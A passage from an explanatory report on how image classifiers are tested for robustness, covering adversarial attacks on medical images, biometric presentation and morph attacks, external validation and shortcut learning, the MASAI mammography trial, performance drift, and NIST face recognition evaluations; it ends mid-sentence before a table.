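Every row uses the same network and the same budget of 8 grey levels. The last figure comes from only 100 test images, so the true value could be anywhere from about 6% to 19%, still far below 61.8%. A simple check would have revealed the problem earlier. When Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have a harmful version nearby, the original attack found one only 60% of the time.

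The first version of this evaluation had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the budget, and one of the defence's developers found it. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

A buyer who reads that a product "withstood adversarial testing" should therefore ask whether the attackers knew how the defence worked and adapted their attack to it. Adapting an attack this way takes expertise, and Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that it could not be automated. That may be changing. In March 2025, the best AI agent that Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested had a success rate of 21% against real research defences. The models in that test are now old, so current ones can probably do better.

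Failed attacks are some evidence of robustness when many capable people have tried. Researchers have attacked adversarial training since at least 2018, and Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues describe defences based on it as the only purely empirical ones that were not eventually broken. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training scales poorly to large models, and that training against one kind of attack does not protect against others.

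### Who would attack a medical image?

Medical classifiers are easy to fool under laboratory conditions. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, trained three networks to detect diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma. The networks' accuracy on clean images was 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6% respectively. A white-box attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.02 (about 5 grey levels, if pixel values run from 0 to 1) reduced all three accuracies to zero.

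Finlayson and colleagues also prepared attacks on separately trained copies of the networks, without using the targets. Under these attacks, accuracy was 0.01% for eye disease, 15.1% for collapsed lungs and 37.9% for melanoma. They call this a black-box attack, but the attacker still knew which network design to copy. The same attack might work less well against a commercial product with an undisclosed design, though they reply that most medical classifiers use one of a few well-known designs.

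*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) argues that people in health care have both the motive and the opportunity to deceive classifiers. American insurers and doctors already fight over billing codes, and fraud is worth an estimated $250 billion. If an insurer paid for removing a mole only when a classifier labelled it malignant, a dishonest dermatologist would profit from altering the photograph. Insurers could gain from altering it so that the mole was labelled benign, and a drug company could improve the apparent result of a trial by altering the scans taken after treatment. Some attackers might mean well, such as a doctor trying to get a needed prescription past an automated refusal.

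The way hospitals work gives attackers an opportunity. Specialists often disagree about borderline images, so a reviewer might not notice that someone had altered one to change its classification. Hospitals are slow to update their software, so known weaknesses remain for years. Swapping in another patient's image is simpler, but insurers can detect that because X-rays and retinas are almost as distinctive as fingerprints. A small perturbation leaves these identifying features intact.

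As of 2019, Finlayson and colleagues had found no such attack in health care, and their case rests on incentives. Those incentives are still a good reason to protect images on which payments depend. They propose that the imaging device store a digital fingerprint of each file at capture, so that investigators could later check whether the file had changed. This protection doesn't require a robust network, but it would not catch an attacker who interfered with the scene or the lens before capture.

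Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao object that worst-case attacks may not represent real medical use, and that the probability of failure under natural corruption is a more practical measure. They don't support this with figures on how often attacks or natural corruption occur, but it is plausible, because every laboratory produces some blurred slides, while an attack needs someone with motive, access and skill. Finlayson and colleagues also say that adversarial noise has a "near-zero probability of occurring by chance".

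*Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) disputes this separation between attacks and accidents. It found that a network for detecting COVID-19 began to fail when attacks changed images by 2.1% of the brightness range. It suggests that hospital systems may already be at risk during routine use, because compression and scanner calibration cause changes of similar size.

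That inference doesn't follow, because the effect of a change depends on its direction as well as its size. Unlike an ordinary defect, an attack brightens or darkens each pixel specifically to cause an error. In the *PRBench* results discussed earlier, an ordinary network stayed correct on 97.6% of copies altered at random by up to 8 grey levels, a larger change than the roughly 5 levels in the COVID-19 study. Compression might be more harmful than random noise, which could be tested by compressing the images and counting the errors.

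A clinic that reads its own X-rays should test with realistic blur and noise first, because nobody there gains from a wrong answer. An insurer that pays claims based on a classifier's output also needs to test with deliberate attacks, because a claimant could gain from a wrong answer.

### Adversarial training under ordinary corruption

If adversarial training also protected against blur and noise, a clinic could benefit from it without ever meeting an attacker. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, tested this on five MedMNIST datasets, using images of 32 by 32 pixels. They trained one network normally and another adversarially, with changes of up to 4 grey levels per pixel (4/255). They then measured balanced accuracy on clean images, on the MedMNIST-C corruptions and under AutoAttack with the same budget. These are the results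 for two of the datasets:

| Images | Training | Clean | Corrupted | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal tissue | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% | About 0% |
| Colorectal tissue | Adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| Retina scans | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% | About 0% |
| Retina scans | Adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% | 59.0% |

On the other three datasets, the adversarially trained networks scored between 64.8% and 73.9% under AutoAttack. Across all five datasets, adversarial training lowered scores on clean images by 2 to 12 percentage points. It improved performance on corrupted images for every dataset except the chest X-rays of pneumonia.

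A further experiment by Mouton and colleagues explains the loss of accuracy on clean images. They altered each training image by at most 4 grey levels so that the first network classified it as a different, randomly chosen category, then relabelled the image with that category. To a pathologist, the images would look unchanged and the labels would look wrong. A new network trained only on these images still classified 59.2% of unaltered tissue images correctly (guessing would give 11%) and 81.6% of unaltered pneumonia X-rays (guessing would give 50%). It must have learned from faint patterns, which Mouton and colleagues call nonrobust features, that people can't see and that small changes can reverse. These features carry real information about the disease, so a network that learns not to use them becomes less accurate on clean images.

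Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many images are corrupted. For the tissue images, adversarial training loses 12.5 points on each clean image and gains 20.9 on each corrupted one. It therefore pays off only if more than

$$\frac{12.5}{12.5+20.9}\approx 37\%$$

of images are as badly corrupted as those in the benchmark. For the retina scans, the break-even share is about 24%. The two invented laboratories in the section on sampling had 10% and 20% corrupted images, so both would make fewer mistakes with ordinary training.

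Even these break-even shares may be too favourable to adversarial training, because Mouton and colleagues did not compare it with training on blurred and noisy images, which would be the obvious alternative for a clinic worried about blur and noise. They acknowledge that such training could shrink the gap, and that they tested only artificial corruptions, one type of network and very small images.

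An average over many corruptions can also hide a weakness that adversarial training does not fix. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, tested changes in contrast on chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound. Networks with adversarial training alone remained sensitive to these changes on the X-rays and ultrasound images. This is unsurprising, because a change in contrast can alter many pixels much more than the attacks used in training do.

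Their own method, RTDA, combines the two kinds of training. The network learns to classify attacked images correctly and to give similar probabilities for the clean, attacked and contrast-altered versions of each image. On X-rays, RTDA handled the contrast change well and came within 3 to 5 points of pure adversarial training under the stronger attacks. On ultrasound, its accuracy stayed above 70% under the strongest attack, while that of RobustAugMix, the earlier method they adapted, fell to about 30%. Pure adversarial training resisted the attacks on ultrasound at least as well, and RTDA lost a little accuracy on clean ultrasound images.

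These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because RTDA was trained on the same kind of contrast changes and a shorter version of the same attack. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues warn against testing this way, since a network can learn to resist one method of attack without becoming robust. A test with several different attacks would be more convincing, and Martínez-Martínez and colleagues plan one.

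They also suggest that the mammogram classifier has some inherent robustness, because even with ordinary training its accuracy stayed above 50% up to an attack size of 5. If that size is the straight-line (Euclidean) length of the change, as seems likely from the values, then spreading it evenly over a 1,024 by 1,024 image would change each pixel by only about 1.2 grey levels. With two equally common categories, guessing would achieve 50%. By contrast, the review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites an experiment in which changes of about one grey level per pixel cut accuracy on mammograms to 23.9%. Attack sizes are hard to interpret unless the paper states how they were measured.

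### Photographs and masks held up to a camera

Someone who wants to deceive a passport gate can rarely alter the image's pixels directly, but can put something in front of the camera. This is called a presentation attack, and the standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test defences against it. Laboratory staff make several types of artefact, such as printed photographs, videos on a screen and masks, and present each type to the system many times. They also present genuine users to measure how often the defence wrongly rejects them.

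The standard defines two error rates for the detector. The attack presentation classification error rate is the share of presentations of one artefact type that the detector classifies as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate is the share of genuine presentations that it classifies as attacks. Both are needed to judge a detector, because one that rejected everyone would make no errors on attacks. When a laboratory tests the complete system, it counts an attack as successful only if the artefact passes the detector and matches the victim.

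Laboratories have to report errors separately for each type of attack, because an attacker will choose whichever works best. Suppose a laboratory tests six types of attack 150 times each. Five never succeed, and the sixth, a silicone mask, succeeds 60 times. The average success rate is 6.7%, but an attacker with a silicone mask succeeds 40% of the time.

Suppose that none of 150 presentations of a printed photograph succeeds. If the trials are independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/150, or 2%, by the rule for runs without failures. But the trials may not be independent. If the staff printed ten photographs and presented each one 15 times, a cautious tester would count ten trials, and the limit would rise to 26%. Even a true rate of 2% might be too high for a phone that allows five attempts, because an attacker whose attempts were independent would get in about 10%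 of the time.

The result does not apply to a new type of artefact. A tester cannot pool six types with 150 error-free presentations each and claim a limit of 0.3% for "presentation attacks", since a seventh type is not a random draw from the same population. Someone may have designed it specifically to beat detectors that stop the other six. Testing with AutoAttack has the same weakness, because it also uses known attacks and a capable attacker adapts.

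The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in without passwords, certifies biometric components after tests by accredited laboratories. Its scheme also limits the attack success rate for each artefact type instead of the average across types. The early requirements allowed a rate of up to 20% per type, or 30 successes in 150 presentations, and FIDO has tightened them since. A buyer therefore needs to know which version of the requirements a certificate refers to and which artefacts the laboratory used. The scheme concentrates on artefacts that need limited time and skill, so certification is weak evidence that a component would resist a well-funded attacker with a custom-made mask.

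NIST's 2023 evaluation compared 82 detection algorithms from 45 developers, all of which work from an ordinary camera image alone, on nine types of attack. Some algorithms detected two or three types well, but none detected all nine. A vendor can therefore make almost any detector look good by advertising only the type of attack it detects best.

### Morphs and injected video

A morph is a different problem because the person at the gate shows their real face, and it is the passport photograph that has been manipulated. One kind of detector examines only the submitted photograph, which a passport office can do when somebody applies. The other compares it with a trusted live photograph of the person presenting the passport, which a border officer can take.

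NIST's 2025 guidance on morph detection shows that detection rates depend heavily on the software used to make the morph. At a setting that wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs, the best single-image detectors caught up to 100% of morphs made with software represented in their training data. With unfamiliar software, the figure could fall below 40%. Detectors that compare two photographs were more consistent, catching between 72% and 90%. Criminals can use software that was not represented in the training data, so the higher single-image figure may overstate how well a detector will perform in use.

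Even a 1% false alarm rate is high for a passport office. If 100 of a million applications contained morphs, a detector that caught 90% of them would find 90 and wrongly flag about 10,000 honest applicants. Staff would need a quick and reliable way to clear those people, such as taking a new photograph at the counter.

Injection attacks, which replace the camera's output with recorded or computer-generated video, usually target remote identity checks on a phone or computer. ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not cover them, because it deals with what a person presents to the sensor. A good synthetic video may also lack the clues that reveal a paper photograph or a mask, such as edges or reflections. A defence has to check both what the video shows and whether it came from the device's camera.

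Standards for testing defences against injection attacks are newer. The European standards body CEN published a technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024, and work has since begun on an international counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456. Counting trials is even harder than with masks, because injection software that the defence can detect will probably fail every time, and software that it can't detect may succeed every time. Running the same software 150 times is closer to one trial than to 150, so a laboratory learns more from trying many different tools a few times each.

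## Medical classifiers at other hospitals and in clinical use

Corruption benchmarks and deliberate attacks both start from images the developer already has. A hospital considering buying a classifier wants to know how it will perform on the hospital's own patients and machines. External validation gives evidence of this by testing the finished model on data from sites not involved in its development. Internal validation uses new images from the sites that supplied the training data.

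### What differs between two hospitals

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical image pretraining-based transfer learning for generalizable and robust diagnosis*, trained networks on X-rays from one hospital to tell benign bone tumours from malignant and intermediate ones. They tested the networks on 95 other patients from that hospital and on 1,867 patients from three other centres.

The images from the other centres were about as bright as those from the first hospital but had much more contrast (0.215 against 0.151, with pixel values from 0 to 1). The patients differed even more, with 37% of tumours benign at the first hospital and 77% at the other centres. Osteochondroma, a harmless growth, made up 6% of cases at the first hospital and 40% elsewhere.

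Pathologists stain tissue slides before scanning, which adds another source of variation. Ren, Li and Chen (2026) explain in *A histopathology image–based computer-aided classification study for oral squamous cell carcinoma* that a slide's colour depends on the laboratory's procedure, the batch of reagents, the scanner and its lighting. A network can learn these colour differences instead of the shape of the cells. Software that adjusts every slide to a standard colour helps, but it can add artefacts or hide real differences between tissues.

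Li and colleagues chose each model's threshold on the training data and kept it for both tests, as a hospital would. Four of their models gave these results:

| Model | AUC, first hospital | AUC, other centres | Sensitivity, first → others | Specificity, first → others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, pretrained on medical images | 0.785 | 0.738 | 80.0% → 57.2% | 71.4% → 74.8% |
| ResNet50, pretrained on everyday photographs | 0.723 | 0.669 | 80.0% → 60.7% | 57.1% → 70.9% |
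| Hand-designed image measurements | 0.694 | 0.518 | 55.0% → 53.3% | 82.9% → 52.8% |
| Age, sex and tumour location, no image | 0.677 | 0.571 | 31.7% → 84.8% | 100% → 28.8% |

The best network's AUC fell by only 0.047, well within the uncertainty of a test on 95 patients, but its sensitivity fell by 23 percentage points. It missed about 186 of the 435 patients with non-benign tumours at the other centres. At its original sensitivity, it would have missed 87. The model without images went from flagging almost nobody to almost everybody, presumably because the new patients differed in age and in where their tumours were.

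Overall accuracy also understates the loss. The best network's accuracy fell from 76.8% at the first hospital to 70.7% at the other centres, but the other centres had more benign tumours, which it classified fairly well. With the first hospital's mix of patients, its error rates at the other centres would give an accuracy of about 64%.

The share of a network's alarms that are correct depends on how common the disease is, even if the network makes errors at the same rate everywhere. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, where 1.2% did. The threshold was set separately at each site so that the network caught 95% of cases. For a network trained at Mount Sinai,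 48% of alarms were correct at Mount Sinai, but only 1.4% were correct at NIH. Specificity also fell, from 43% at Mount Sinai to 18% at NIH, but even at 43%, only 2.0% of alarms at NIH would have been correct.

### Networks that recognise the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained networks on each hospital's images and on both together, then tested them on new patients from the same hospitals and on X-rays from Indiana. The AUCs were:

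| Training images | Mount Sinai | NIH | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 and 0.733 when Zech and colleagues tested each hospital separately. The difference arises because pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images than in the NIH images. If one X-ray with pneumonia and one without are picked at random, the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH in 73% of pairs. Both come from the same hospital in 25% of pairs, and the hospitals are reversed in 2%. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets the 73% right and, on average, half of the 25%, which gives an AUC of about 0.86 without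 using any information about the lungs.

A network can easily apply such a rule. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the picture to show left and right. Removing the marker wouldn't solve the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

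Even within one hospital, Mount Sinai, a network separated ward X-rays from emergency department X-rays without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% versus 33%). The researchers noticed the visible differences only when they went through the images by hand.

Relying on cues like these, which go along with the disease in the training data but aren't signs of it, is known as shortcut learning. To test whether differences in disease frequency encourage it, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall, 5% of patients had pneumonia in every set, and only the split between the hospitals changed:

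| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, the two hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network did better on pooled images from those hospitals. This is good evidence of a shortcut, because the experiment varied nothing else. The Indiana column suggests that the shortcut also harmed performance elsewhere, but this is less certain. Indiana supplied only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so each of its figures could be off by about 0.09 in either direction.

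The results on the natural data need careful reading for the same reason. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, which is higher than its score at either of its own hospitals and higher than the Indiana scores of the networks trained at one hospital. Training on both hospitals therefore probably did no harm in Indiana. Zech and colleagues stress the fall from 0.931, but it would be a mistake to expect 0.931 at any single hospital.

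Testing with added noise would not reveal this problem. A blurred or grainy X-ray from Mount Sinai still has its marker in the same corner, so a network that recognises the hospital can give the same answer as it did for the clean image. That answer will usually be correct, because the test images come from the same two hospitals. A robustness certificate would not reveal the problem either, since a network can be stable around every image and still base its predictions on the marker.

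### Shortcuts that survive external validation

In 2020, several research groups built COVID-19 detectors by taking X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another. Any systematic difference between the two collections then matches the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a detector of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Their 408 positive images came mostly from figures in scientific publications and other online sources, and their 112,120 negative images came from NIH. When they tested the detector on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain, it lost half of its predictive performance. A network trained on the Spanish images also lost performance when tested on the first dataset, although its positive and negative images came from the same region.

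DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the gap in performance. Simpler networks lost as much performance, so network size didn't explain the gap. Some Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but no visible sign of disease in the lungs, which would make any detector look worse. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

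Their most direct evidence came from editing the images. Swapping the left-right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray raised the negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 about a million-fold and lowered the positive image's odds by a factor of about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised its odds about 700-fold. These are single examples, but any hospital that can edit an image and rerun the classifier could repeat the test on its own X-rays.

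A good result at another hospital doesn't rule out shortcuts. Networks can identify a patient's sex and the direction of the beam from an X-ray, and DeGrave and colleagues found that they can still do so at new hospitals. If staff everywhere X-ray the sickest patients in bed, with the beam from the front, a network that relies on the beam's direction will do well in every external validation. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detects the tube will score well on old images from any hospital but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

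External validation also covers only the hospitals in the sample. Zech and colleagues cite a large study of eye photographs in which the AUC ranged from 0.889 to 0.983 between external sites, so one site's result is a weak guide to the next. Suppose a classifier meets its target at three external hospitals. Even if these were a random sample of possible buyers, the rule for test runs without failures gives a 95% upper limit of

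$$1-0.05^{1/3}\approx 63\%$$

on the share of hospitals where it would miss the target. The number of patients doesn't change this limit, because here the independent unit is the hospital. Bringing it down to 5% would take 59 hospitals without a failure. For most buyers, a test on a few hundred of their own past images would be more informative than another distant hospital's result.

### Equal test scores, different networks

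The hospital shortcut raised the pooled test score, so a developer aiming for a high score would tend to end up with a network that uses it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem that can arise even when a shortcut doesn't raise the score. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different networks that score equally well on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but weren't used in training.

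Suppose that every pneumonia X-ray in a training set shows a haze in the lungs and also comes from a portable machine, and that no other X-ray has either feature. A network that relies on the haze and a network that relies on traces of the portable machine will both classify every held-out image correctly. In an outpatient clinic with no portable machines, the first network still works, but the second misses every case. The developer cannot tell them apart by their held-out scores, and which one training produces can depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used at the start.

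D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect by training the same network several times on the same data, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the network's starting numbers. They then ran stress tests, which evaluate a network on inputs chosen to check a particular behaviour. The stress test for eye photographs used a type of camera that did not appear in the training data, and the one for pictures of skin conditions compared performance across skin types. In both cases, networks with almost equal ordinary scores differed more on the stress test.

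That spread distinguishes underspecification from a shortcut that improves the held-out score. If ten retrained copies all lose 10 points at a new hospital, the training data probably led them all to the same mistake, and the developer needs different data. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of skin photographs on which doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious lesions, so that the ink predicted cancer. If some copies lose 2 points and others 20, training has already produced some good networks. The developer can choose among the copies with a stress test, possibly without losing ordinary accuracy, but needs fresh data to measure how well the chosen copy performs.

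An external validation therefore applies only to the particular trained network that was tested. If a vendor retrains its product using the same method and data, it produces a different network. The old result doesn't automatically apply to the new network, even if the internal score is identical.

### Do corruption scores predict performance at a new site?

On current evidence, a corruption score helps predict how a classifier will handle the corruption it simulates, but is a poor guide to shifts in general. The best evidence comes from everyday photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 networks under 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, such as noise, blur and attacks. Others used unmodified photographs from new sources, including a second ImageNet test set that some of the same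 researchers had helped collect by repeating the original procedure.

Networks that are more accurate on ordinary photographs are usually more accurate on new ones as well. To separate robustness from general quality, Taori and colleagues define the effective robustness of a network $f$ as

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new photographs, and $\beta$ gives the accuracy that ordinary networks with the same standard score usually reach on them. If networks that score 90% on the standard test usually score 80% on the new one, a network that scores 90% and 76% has an effective robustness of −4 points.

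By this measure, robustness to synthetic changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to the new photographs. Most techniques designed to improve robustness didn't help. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were small. Three of the best networks trained this way gained between 1.1 and 2.1 points, while one trained on 300 million images lost 0.2.

Adversarially trained networks show why a good effective robustness score isn't enough. On a test with neighbouring video frames, which look almost the same to people, they were on average 6.7 points more accurate than expected from their standard scores. But their standard scores were so much lower than those of comparable networks with ordinary training that they were still 8.5 points less accurate on these frames.

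Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, found that the choice of corruptions affects how well a robustness test predicts the loss of accuracy on images from new sources. They sorted 40 corruptions into six groups, such as blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions. Networks that were robust to one corruption tended to be robust to others in the same group (an average correlation of 0.67) but not to those in other groups (0.10). Selections of six corruptions from only two groups had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.70 with the loss of accuracy on five collections of images from new sources, some of photographs and others of sketches or artworks. Selections with one corruption from each of the six groups reached 0.68 to 0.76, and selections of 18, three from each group, reached 0.71 to 0.80.

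These correlations look stronger than Taori and colleagues' results, partly because Laugros and colleagues measured the full drop in accuracy without subtracting what the standard score predicts. A correlation of 0.7 also accounts for only about half of the variation between networks. The correlation depends on the shift, too. For one established benchmark, it was 0.92 with losses on the second ImageNet test set and 0.44 with losses on drawings and other artistic depictions of the same objects. Laugros and colleagues also cite evidence that robustness to synthetic blur strongly predicts robustness to real blur, which is encouraging for a clinic that knows blur is its main problem.

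There is much less evidence from medical images. Li and colleagues moved the box that marks each tumour by up to 30% in random directions, 50 times per case. Networks pretrained on medical images were more stable than those pretrained on everyday photographs, and also had higher AUCs at the other centres. This fits the idea that robustness to synthetic changes predicts robustness to real ones, but the study compares only two kinds of pretraining on two network designs. A conclusive study would test dozens of medical networks on the same corruptions and at the same outside hospitals.

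A developer can use corruptions to explain a drop in performance found in external validation. The X-rays from Li and colleagues' other centres had more contrast, and the best network missed more tumours there. The wrist fracture model in the benchmark section also missed far more fractures after contrast enhancement. If raising the contrast of the first hospital's images to the other centres' level lowered sensitivity from 80% to about 57%, contrast would be the likely cause, and adjusting the images might restore sensitivity. If sensitivity hardly changed, the different mix of tumours would be the more likely cause.

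### Refused photographs in Thai clinics

External validation usually relies on stored images that somebody has already judged usable. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses had to take the pictures. They were studying a Google classifier that looks for eye damage from diabetes. In earlier tests on stored photographs, its sensitivity and specificity had both exceeded 90%.

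In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) for low quality. Many clinics took photographs in rooms they couldn't darken properly, which made the pictures dim or blurred. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images in which they could see the eye reasonably well. Under the study's rules, patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist, so someone with healthy eyes could face a long journey and a day off work. The system ran on a remote server, so slow internet connections also held up the queue.

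Refusals may have affected more than 21% of patients. If each patient needs one usable photograph of each eye, the share with at least one refusal could range from 21%, if refusals always affected both eyes, to 43%, if they never did.

Accuracy on accepted images leaves out the patients whose images were refused, as it did for the face recognition services that refused corrupted photographs. A stricter quality check protects the classifier from images it might misread, but a refusal is a bigger problem in a rural clinic than in a hospital with a specialist on site. Beede and colleagues did not measure diagnostic accuracy, so their study can't show whether the strict check prevented mistakes. It does show that lighting, internet speed and the rule for refused images can determine whether a classifier is useful. A developer could have found the lighting problem with a few days of photographs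 from the clinics.

### A randomized trial of mammography screening

A randomized trial can measure what happens to patients when a classifier becomes part of their care. The largest body of such evidence on medical images comes from breast screening, particularly the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden's public screening programme. The trial randomly assigned each woman's mammograms to either the usual process, in which two radiologists read every examination, or one supported by software called Transpara. The two groups therefore differed in age, risk and other characteristics only by chance.

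Transpara gives each examination a score from 1 to 10. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026), two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the rest. The radiologists could also see what the software had marked.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) summarises the trial's interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without, a difference that chance could just about explain. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. In the later analysis, the detection rates were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with the software, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026). That is about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two.

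Finding more cancers is useful only if it prevents harm. An important measure is therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without, a reduction of 12%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. This met the trial's aim of showing that the software was not unacceptably worse, but it doesn't establish that the software prevents interval cancers.

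Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, with specificity at 98.5% in both groups. Trials of screening calculate sensitivity as the share of all cancers that screening found, so the figure with the software is

$$\frac{6.4}{6.4+1.55}\approx 80.5\%$$

This share rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if some of them would never have caused trouble. Screening with the software found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. The other 1.2 may be cancers that the next screening round would have found, or slow-growing ones that would never have mattered. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the position paper cites as a sign of real benefit. That is reasonable, but harmless cancers also tend to be small and confined to the breast. The next round should help settle the question, because if the software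 finds dangerous cancers early, fewer should remain to be found two years later.

The main limitation for robustness is that MASAI tested the software and the radiologists together. If Transpara gave a cancer a score of 3, a radiologist still read the images and could find it. The trial could therefore have had a good result even if the classifier made quite a few mistakes, provided that people caught them. A hospital that copies the whole process, with similar machines, patients and radiologists, can expect similar results, but a hospital that replaces its only reader with the software cannot rely on the trial. Other studies have used software differently, and their results apply to the arrangements they tested. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), for example, describes software used as an independent third reader after two radiologists.

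The position paper also cites two non-randomized studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. Their designs are weaker because something else may have changed along with the software, but similar gains in several studies make it less likely that MASAI's result was specific to Sweden.

### Updates and drift

The software and its surroundings keep changing after a trial ends. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. Researchers in Norway compared that version with version 2.1 on the same archive of mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The share hardly changed for interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%).

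The update looks like an improvement, but in the Swedish process the score decides whether a second radiologist reads the examination. The workload rises if the new version also gives a 10 to more healthy women, and more women get only one reader if it gives a 10 to fewer. A screening programme that installs version 2.1 no longer uses the exact process the trial tested, so it should at least compare the share of top scores before and after the update.

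Performance can also change while the software stays the same, because patients, machines or the disease change (performance drift). In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) give an example from research rather than from a product in clinical use. Their COVID-19 network had an AUC of 0.76 on X-rays from the dataset it was developed on, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which continued until January 2022.

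The later date of the second dataset may explain some of the fall in performance, since vaccination and new variants could have changed how the disease looks in the lungs. But the two datasets overlap in time by almost a year, so other explanations need to be considered. The first result may have been too high by chance, because a random division of the data can put unusually easy images in the test set. Shenouda and colleagues examined this possibility by dividing the first dataset again 200 times. A clinic that sees performance fall after installing a classifier should also ask whether the original figure was too high.

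A screening programme can take years to notice a fall in sensitivity. Suppose it screens 10,000 women a year, 80 of whom have a cancer that screening should find. If its true sensitivity is 80%, the yearly estimate will usually lie between about 71% and 89%. A drop of 7 points, as large as the gain in MASAI, could easily go unnoticed in one year's figures. The figures are also delayed, because interval cancers are found only during the two years after screening.

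The share of examinations that get the top score is available immediately. If it is normally 10%, a month with 830 examinations should give between about 8% and 12%, so a jump to 15% after a new machine arrives would stand out within weeks. A steady share is weaker evidence that the software still works, because it could be giving the top score to the wrong women at the same overall rate. Only follow-up of the patients would reveal that.

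## Face recognition in official evaluations and police use

Evidence about the faces that recognition systems miss comes mainly from official tests, in which the testers know who is in every photograph. This is because police who scan a crowd seldom learn which wanted people walked past the camera undetected, whereas breast screening programmes eventually learn about most of the dangerous cancers they missed, when the women fall ill.

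### NIST's one-to-one tests

Developers send NIST finished software for its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have never seen. In the one-to-one test, NIST compares photographs of different people to find the threshold at which an algorithm reaches a fixed false match rate. It then compares pairs of photographs of the same person and reports the share that the algorithm fails to match at that threshold. Fixing the false match rate makes the results comparable, because a score of 0.8 can mean something different in each product.

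For the edition of 1 September 2026, 21 developers submitted software. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* gives the lowest miss rates for five kinds of pair:

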